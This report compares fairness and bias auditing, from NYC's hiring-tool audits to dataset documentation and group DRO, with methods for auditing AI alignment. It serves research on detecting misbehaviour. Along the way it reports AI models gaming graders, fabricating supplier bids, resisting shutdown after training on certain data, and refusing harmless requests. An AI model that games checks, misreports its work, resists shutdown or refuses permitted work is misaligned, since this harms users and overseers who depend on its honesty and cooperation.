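CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate these names with bad things, which then affected its programming, as in emergent misalignment. This is only a guess, and the rates are equally compatible with a model that aims to sabotage Tibetan infrastructure. In one example, though, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, and code that doesn't run is of little use to a saboteur. Details like this are needed to distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal, because either can cause a disparity in rates.

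### Requirements that training left out

CrowdStrike could guess which topics were sensitive, but it is harder to find out how a model behaves on topics nobody has thought to test. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose estimating this by sampling. They present their approach as a theory of alignment, not a fairness method, but it closely resembles a group-by-group audit, and they adapted their related training procedure from work on fair classification.

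A large collection of requirements can replace a single overall objective. Each requirement specifies a way to score mistakes, a type of situation, and the highest acceptable average loss in that situation. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another might cover collisions in hazardous situations. Under a single objective, a car could improve its overall average by driving slightly better on wide roads and much worse in rare emergencies. With separate thresholds, good driving on wide roads cannot make up for the collisions, just as an employer cannot offset a low hiring rate for one group with a high rate for another.

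Developers train the model on some of the requirements. An auditor then draws new ones at random from the same population and measures how much worse the model does on them. If a model's average loss on a requirement is r and the threshold is τ, the violation is (r − τ)² when r exceeds τ, and zero otherwise. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate it within an error ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, the auditor can use N new requirements with k examples each, where

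N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, or 3,506, and k is 10. The auditor also needs 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, again with ten new examples each, for a total of 70,120 examples.

The formula allows for two sources of error in each average. Sampling 3,506 requirements can shift the average by up to 0.025. Using only ten examples per requirement can add as much as another 0.025, because chance can make an acceptable model appear to exceed a threshold, and its violation cannot fall below zero to offset this. Each average is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and the difference between them to within 0.1.

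An error of 0.1 allows large violations, because the violations are squared. Suppose a model misbehaves in 35 per cent of cases on every new requirement, where the threshold is 5 per cent. It exceeds the threshold by 0.3 each time, so its average squared violation is 0.09, and the guarantee does not distinguish it from a model with no violations. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that needs far fewer examples when the error is small, because it tests most requirements on very few examples and only some on many. However, they prove that the number of new requirements must still grow in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case.

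A simpler pass/fail test needs far fewer examples. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of requirements. By the paper's formula, 60 new requirements with 35 examples each are enough, provided the model passes all 60. The drawback is that an acceptable model may fail. A model exactly at a threshold will often exceed it by chance, and one such result is enough to withhold the certificate.

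For misgeneralized goals, the main difficulty is obtaining suitable requirements. If every requirement in the population puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, the CoinRun agent will satisfy all 3,506. Developers don't have to list every suspect feature, but they do have to build a population of requirements varied enough to include some that reveal the fault. That may be easier, since they don't need to know in advance which requirements those are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they warn that it might miss the same faults as the model under test. If developers use the results to choose or adjust the model, the guarantee no longer holds and they need to test it again on new requirements.

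### Rare failures

Hiring and rejection are both fairly common, so a few hundred applicants are often enough to reveal a large disparity. The worst failures of an AI system may be far rarer. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail in about 3,000 of them.

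Dividing the trials among groups weakens the conclusion about each group. With 100 topics and 100 trials per topic, the failure rate on any given topic could still be about 3 per cent even if the auditor sees no failures. To lower that bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials on that topic without a failure. Even then, the trials would have to contain the same mix of situations as ordinary use. If a misgeneralized goal affects behaviour only when the model can move large sums of money, trials in which it can't do so will not reveal the goal, however many are run.

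### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to publish disparate impact tests of their automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. Every year an independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

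Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions reached in other ways. *Null Compliance* found 13 different audit reports, and its title refers to the fact that it is impossible to tell whether a company without one is breaking the law. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

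Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were successful, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

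s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of a group's 100 known applicants and 60 per cent of the most successful group. The published ratio is 0.83. If another 50 applicants are of unknown race, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11. Across the audits with the necessary numbers, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the group being compared. That is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones.

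Alignment tests have missing data too. In the earlier example based on Jaipersaud and Creager's work, 20 of 100 runs reached a decision and 15 of those ended in harm. If the other 80 runs had continued to a decision, the rate of harm could have been anything from 15 to 95 per cent. Readers can't calculate this range if an audit publishes only the number of harmful runs.

The New York law lets audits use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there is too little historical data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the impact ratios reflected the generator instead of the hiring tool. Other audits pooled data from several employers. Employers set different cut-off scores, so a pooled audit may reveal little about any particular employer, and a comparison at the median may reveal little about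 one that interviews only the top 5 per cent. Similarly, when an AI developer tests a model with one system prompt and set of tools, the results may not show how the model behaves when a customer uses different ones.

The city did little to correct these problems, and in December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the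 department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under a new commissioner.

Most of these faults come from how the city wrote and enforced the law, not from comparing groups. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend stronger audits, with a central public archive, standard formats and a wider range of protected groups. But AI developers, like New York's employers, often choose the tests, the data and what to publish. A rule that required them to test for misalignment without specifying those choices would probably produce audits with similar faults.

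### The federal retreat

The US government has turned against disparate impact as a legal standard. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department announced that the EEOC's guidelines had "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument when it gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. If unequal results can make a company liable whatever its motives, it may start choosing people by race to make the results equal.

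The legal opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Some states are tightening their rules instead. Amendments to Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

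Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the federal opinion a risk to employers. Other defenders of the doctrine are more concerned about losing the data. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, a federal record of companies' workforces. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to oppose this, arguing that people can deny disparities that nobody records. Local Law 144 takes its list of racial groups from the EEO-1 report, so New York may need to write its own list.

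The dispute is about whether a disparity should make a company liable, not whether it is informative. But the worry that employers will hire to meet a ratio has a counterpart in alignment. If regulators penalised developers for every difference in misbehaviour between topics, a developer could comply by making a model refuse more requests, or by training it on the topics in the test. Either change would make the misbehaviour rates converge without changing the model's goal. This is a reason to use disparities to decide what to investigate, and to keep some of the test topics secret.

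### Equal results from tools that may not work

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the whole approach has achieved little. He argues that fairness is a property of an institution and its decisions, and that the statistics of the algorithm inside it are only loosely connected to what happens to people. For example, when courts in Kentucky introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, release increased similarly for both groups, but judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, which an audit of the scores alone would not have found.

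He objects that bias audits in hiring don't test whether the tools work. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent researchers test whether its software predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate much higher scores when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that gives higher scores for a bookshelf can still have an impact ratio of 1 if bookshelves are equally common in every group. Vendors have used their bias audits as publicity.

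He credits the fairness movement with some successes. Under public or legal pressure, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and police in the UK altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He also concedes that it is hard to tell whether small improvements delay deeper reforms. His evidence shows that vendors benefited from bias audits while avoiding validity tests, but it does not show that the audits are why nobody ran those tests.

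Comparing groups can also reveal that a tool does not work, as it did with the hospital software, but Obermeyer and colleagues had health records to check the scores against. Local Law 144 requires audits to report only selection rates, with no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Narayanan's criticism is strongest against audits like these, which have no independent way to tell whether decisions were correct.

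An alignment audit can have the same weakness. If a model misleads all users equally often, comparing groups of users will show no disparity, and low rates of misbehaviour on every topic may only mean that the test is bad at detecting it. Auditors can at least check how well the test detects misbehaviour by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how many it catches, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their secret biases. An auditor who compares misbehaviour across topics could do the same with models trained to misbehave on only one topic, including some topics too rare for the audit to group separately.

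## Dataset documentation and predicting what training will teach

Unlike the tests described so far, which all need a trained model, dataset documentation is available before training starts. A developer can use it to predict how a model will behave, or to find the cause of a fault that has already appeared. It works much better for finding causes, though mostly for someone who also has the data.

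### What the documents cover

Electronic components come with datasheets that state their operating limits. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed similar documents for training data. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others may use it for, and who will maintain it.

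Most of the questions correspond to a known kind of failure. One is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. A face recogniser trained mostly on images of light-skinned men will do badly on other people. Another is whether the creators kept the raw data, because without it nobody can undo a bad cleaning step. The creators also have to say whether they observed each value directly or inferred it from something else. The makers of the hospital software would have had to write that they were using the cost of care as a label to stand for need. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, since part of the purpose is to make creators think about their dataset.

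Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a similar document for text and speech in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. A data statement records which variety of a language the data contain, who the speakers were, and who labelled the data. Annotators who don't know a dialect may mark harmless phrases in it as offensive, and a model trained on their labels will learn the mistake.

Model cards describe the finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers state a model's intended uses and report its accuracy separately for different groups, so that readers could see a bad result for one group even when the average was good. The "system cards" that AI companies now publish with new models grew out of model cards and are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 240 pages long.

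### Who fills them in, and whether it helps

Popular datasets have fairly complete documentation, but obscure ones have very little. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even the good cards had little detail on biases and limitations, where an auditor would most want it. The section that covers them, on considerations for using the data, took up only 2.1 per cent of the text.

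Model cards have the same weakness. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 of them and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often skipped those on limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. The increase suggests that users like model cards, but it doesn't show that they used the models more safely.

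Boyd (2021) found some direct evidence that datasheets change what engineers notice. In the study, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while using a deliberately problematic dataset to solve a problem. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and an engineer who notices a problem may still train on the data. The dataset's problems were also known in advance, whereas a creator who has missed a problem will leave it out of the datasheet.

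### Rewards and training summaries

A datasheet describes a fixed collection of examples, but a system that learns by reinforcement learning produces much of its own data as it acts. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a document, the Reward Report, that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and how they will watch for unwanted effects. The designers update it whenever they change the system or learn something from its use. One of the paper's worked examples is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta.

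A Reward Report would have been very useful for the boat that went in circles. The designers would have had to write that points stood in for finishing the race, and a reader might have asked how else a boat could earn points. A Reward Report would have helped less with CoinRun, because its "reward" entry, 10 points for reaching the coin, would have been correct. The fault was in the levels, so a datasheet for the level generator would have been more useful, but only if its author had thought the coin's position worth recording.

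AI companies publish little documentation of the data used to train their largest models. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 4.8 as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and covers post-training in one general sentence. A section called "Training data review" describes how the model behaved during reinforcement learning rather than the data itself. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of training episodes, had another model summarise them, and looked for anything surprising. In roughly 0.1 per cent of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This review may be more informative about misgeneralized goals than a description of the data, because it shows what the model was learning to do.

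Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 must publish a summary of the content used to train them. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce this duty with fines. The Commission's template covers the kinds and amounts of data, the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and any user data or synthetic data. The summaries are mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a developer used their material. They are too coarse to predict how a model will behave, since two datasets from the same sources can have very different effects on a model.

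### Data that teach more than they seem to

In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, for example, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment* recounts that the effect disappeared with a second version of the data, in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The answers contained the same kind of flaws in both versions, so a datasheet that recorded only "programs with security flaws" would have described both equally well.

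A careful reader of the insecure code might have been suspicious, but the training data in subliminal learning gives a reader no reason for suspicion. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, even though the numbers did not refer to owls.

These examples may be unusual, so Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues needed many more to find out how well people can predict such effects in general. In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (2026), they assembled 6,575 small datasets that each make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

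Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers, who had to pick the resulting behaviour from the list of eight. They excluded four researchers who failed to recognise a dataset that openly displayed its behaviour. The other 21 made 168 predictions. They saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86 per cent of the time.

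Guessing does so well because the average dataset induced about four of the eight behaviours, and Ye and colleagues decided after the study to accept any behaviour the dataset induced as correct. They had originally planned to accept only the behaviour that a dataset was meant to induce. By that standard, the researchers making predictions got about 35 of 168 right, or 21 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the model and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

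The stricter score is the better measure of the model's skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets happened to induce. That answer accounts for most of the gap between its stricter score of 57 per cent and its looser score of 86 per cent. Giving that answer every time would have earned a looser score of about 67 per cent, higher than the researchers' score. The model was still much better than the researchers at identifying the intended effect.

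The researchers' task may have been harder than ordinary auditing, because Ye and colleagues had looked for datasets with surprising effects. But it was easier in another way, because the researchers had a list that contained the answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. In a separate test without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 had four guesses at each dataset's effect, and none was right for 19 per cent of the datasets.

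It is also unclear how far the results extend to real post-training. The datasets are synthetic, contain about 150 examples each, and affect only single replies. Many of the effects are modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same data. However, 72 per cent of the datasets induced their behaviour in all five other models tested. For most of the datasets, then, the effect did not depend entirely on the model, so reading the data could help predict it. The effects that were hardest to predict carried over less often, in 53 per cent of cases.

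### Forecasting from the data

A more practical forecast is whether training on a given dataset will make a given model worse in a particular way. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. To find the correct forecasts, they trained each model on each dataset and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose bad answers significantly more often than before training and the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

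Frontier models did badly when asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the study by Ye and colleagues, where the model had to identify an effect that each dataset was known to have. Here it had to judge whether there would be any effect, and usually there was none.

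Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into parts. An AI auditor searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. From this report, a language model scores how coherently the data push towards the failure in question (γ). The highest such score across all 16 failures measures how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind (B). The forecaster adds how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs (α) and how often the model already shows it (b). It then calculates the probability p of the failure from

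ln[p / (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

where the weights w come from runs with weaker models and other datasets. This reduces the problem to something like credit scoring, with a few numbers and a weight for each.

The forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the balanced test. Given one case with a failure and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80 per cent of the time. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 per cent would have given an error of 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases nearly as well when it received the same four numbers, but its error was 0.206, worse than that of the constant forecast.

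Nearly all the weight was on B, the general push towards misbehaviour. The forecaster is therefore better at recognising that a dataset is corrupting than at predicting what will go wrong. Someone still has to name each failure in advance, though Chen and colleagues suggest that B might one day be used to warn of failures nobody has named. All their datasets had 1,000 examples, and the models learned only by imitating example answers, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

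They also used the forecasts to clean data. They started with 1,000 ordinary conversations, removed the examples that a classifier flagged with the forecaster's help, and trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, this filter led to the least added misalignment for three of the models and tied with a simpler filter for the fourth. However, removing the same number of examples at random sometimes did as well, and in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

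Reading the examples doesn't help with data like the owl numbers, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, looked at how a model represents the data. They fed the examples to a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on them and averaged its activations at each layer. They then multiplied this average by a strength setting and added it to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the data contain a hidden preference for pandas, the added activations may make the model mention pandas more often, as training on the data would. The method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time needed to train and test the model.

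The test datasets carried hidden preferences of this kind, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything in them. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named the preferred item were as follows:

| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
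| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but would have led a developer to expect a mild preference instead of an obsession. The fourth has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the model's liking for New York, so the loss probably came from the training itself, an effect that averaging the data cannot capture.

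The reported predictions may also be better than a developer would get in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which strength was best, and the choice matters. For Reagan, raising the strength from 2 to 3 made the model produce nonsense and lowered the predictions from around 20 per cent to between 0 and 12 per cent.

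Existing documentation gives a forecaster less to work with than either method. But the auditor's report in Chen and colleagues' system is in effect a short datasheet, written to answer a question that Gebru and colleagues did not include, namely what sort of assistant would give these answers. That question seems worth adding, as does the question of how much of the data portrays AI systems as dangerous. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and part of the effect survived post-training. A datasheet could easily record the amount of such text, which here would have helped to predict the models' behaviour.

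### Tracing a known fault

Claude Opus 4.7 had a training component on business skills and dealing with adversarial agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic found after the release that this component had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had all the data, but apparently nobody foresaw the effect.

Opus 4.8 was indeed more honest. Anthropic reports that it showed a tenth as much overconfidence as Opus 4.7 on one test and never misreported flawed results on another. Other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement. Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. At the highest effort setting in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Removing one component from Opus 4.8 did not prevent dishonesty in its successor,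 Claude Opus 5, which set a record in a later run with an average of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026)).

Most faults are less dramatic. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such behaviour to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing. If the examples that contradict a user all respond to messages written in a certain form, a model may learn to contradict anyone who writes in that form. This is a spurious correlation, like using grass to recognise cows, but it affects when the model applies a behaviour rather than how it recognises an object.

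They built one tool to find such faults and another to explain them. The first, SURF, starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, for example "is in Russian" or "uses formal vocabulary". Another model scores the answers for how badly they show the fault. Features from the worst cases become more likely to appear in the next round, and the search usually settles down within 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of the final 75 results for each model that really showed the fault:

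| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
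| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures measure how easily the search found failures, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100, for example, means that the search easily filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused. The results were not flukes of wording, since the models still failed tens of per cent of the time on average when Murray and colleagues rephrased the worst prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The exception was the search for needless mathematics.

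The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, so it was used only on Tülu 3, a model that Ai2 built by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 has published all the post-training data. TURF takes a faulty answer and picks out the features responsible for the fault, such as "provides extensive code examples". It finds the 1,000 training answers with the most similar features, then counts the features of their prompts. The suspected trigger is the most common prompt feature that also appears in the prompt that led to the faulty answer.

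Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a user's language was formal. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 closest training answers were to prompts with elaborate, formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also attributed other companies' models to Ai2. The cause was 220 examples, out of 940,000, that trained it to name Ai2 as its own maker.

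Such matches are only correlations, so Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained. Tülu 3 tends to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data include about 250 questions that credit an invention to the wrong person, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?", with answers that reject the claim. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about correctly credited inventions. Removing false claims or adding true ones made the models less likely to reject true facts, and all the models still rejected over 90 per cent of false claims. Rejections of true facts fell further when the researchers removed the whole dataset that the false claims came from, which has about 11,000 examples and teaches the model to push back against users.

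A datasheet for those 11,000 examples would have given little warning. It could have accurately listed their purpose as teaching a model to reject false premises, but hardly anything else in the mixture showed the model accepting a true premise in the same form. Developers therefore need a record of the whole mixture. They could then check whether each chunk's prompts have similar prompts elsewhere that call for the opposite response, which is the same remedy as putting the coin in random places.

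Documentation helps developers trace faults mainly by serving as an index to the data they have kept. A developer who has recorded which chunk each example came from and what it was for can find a likely cause of a fault, remove it and check the result. Outsiders can rarely do this. Murray and colleagues found faults in Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini but could not trace them, and the kind of summary that EU law requires would not have let them count how often the word "elucidate" appeared in the training data.

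The method also has limits for developers with full access. Murray and colleagues traced faults only to example answers, and found that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what those examples teach. If a system learned a goal through reinforcement learning, the cause may be in the tasks or the rewards, which TURF does not search. TURF would also fail on the owl numbers, because it searches for training answers that resemble the faulty one, and a list of numbers does not resemble an answer that expresses a fondness for owls.

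## Bias mitigation methods in training

A developer who has traced a fault to certain training examples can remove them, but the model may then lose other things it learned from those examples. Fairness researchers have developed ways to keep the data and change how the model learns from them. Some methods give more weight to the group on which the model performs worst, some add pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted feature, and some penalise the model for depending on that feature. Alignment researchers have tried versions of all three.

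### Training for the worst-off group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3 per cent of new images correctly overall, but only 60 per cent for the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

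Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 images contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks instead for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g]

Here E is the average of the loss ℓ over the examples (x, y) in group g. The maximum is the highest average loss of any group, and the goal of training is to make it as low as possible. This requires a group label for every training example, but group labels aren't needed once the model is in use.

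Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin in CoinRun is at the end of the level in 98 per cent of training levels and elsewhere in the other 2 per cent. An agent that always runs to the end succeeds in all the levels of the first kind and, by accident, in 10 per cent of the second. Its average is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 = 98.2 per cent, and its worst-group score is 10 per cent. An agent that looks for the coin has a harder task, so it succeeds in only 97 per cent of levels of either kind. Ordinary training favours the running agent because its average is higher (98.2 against 97 per cent), while group DRO favours the coin-seeking agent because its worst-group score is higher (97 against 10 per cent).

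If the coin is at the end of every training level, the levels form only one group. The running agent scores 100 and the coin-seeking agent 97, and no reweighting of the levels can make the running agent score lower than the coin-seeking agent, because the running agent succeeds in all of them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls a spurious correlation "complete" when the unwanted rule gives the right answer on every training example, as it does here.

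In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested a complete correlation using images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the network was supposed to learn to identify the vehicle. On new images that paired either digit with either vehicle, group DRO did no better than guessing. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that several other methods also fail when the correlation is complete.

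However, a few exceptions can be enough to prevent the wrong goal without reweighting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* recounts that moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels did this in the real CoinRun. The invented example is less favourable because it assumes an agent that seeks the coin succeeds less often elsewhere.

Exceptions can also fail to help, because a large network may memorise them. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. With group DRO and the usual settings, the network got every training image right, including all the blond men. On new images, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent, the same as with ordinary training. When training was stopped early, before the network could fit every image, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3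 per cent with group DRO, compared with 25 per cent with ordinary training. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Developers cannot label the levels that would reveal a wrong goal if they do not know which goal to suspect. Fairness researchers have a similar problem when a company does not know its users' race or accent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that a system that serves a group badly can get worse for that group over time, since people whom a speech recogniser misunderstands may stop using it and so disappear from its future training data. In one of their simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but one had almost vanished after 500 rounds of retraining.

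Their solution is to train against the worst possible reweighting of the data, within a limit r on how far the new weights may depart from the original ones. If a group makes up a share α of the data, then setting

r = (1/α − 1)²

guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's loss. Making the worst case low therefore protects the group, whoever belongs to it. The developer needs to know only the size of the smallest group worth protecting.

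The guarantee is much less useful for small groups. For a group that makes up 20 per cent of the data, r is 16, so a reweighting can put all the weight on one in every 17 examples. For a 2 per cent group, r is 2,401, and all the weight can fall on about one in every 2,400. Many of those examples will be hard for reasons unrelated to any group, such as a bad recording. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against so many possibilities can make a model too pessimistic, so they preferred labelled groups.

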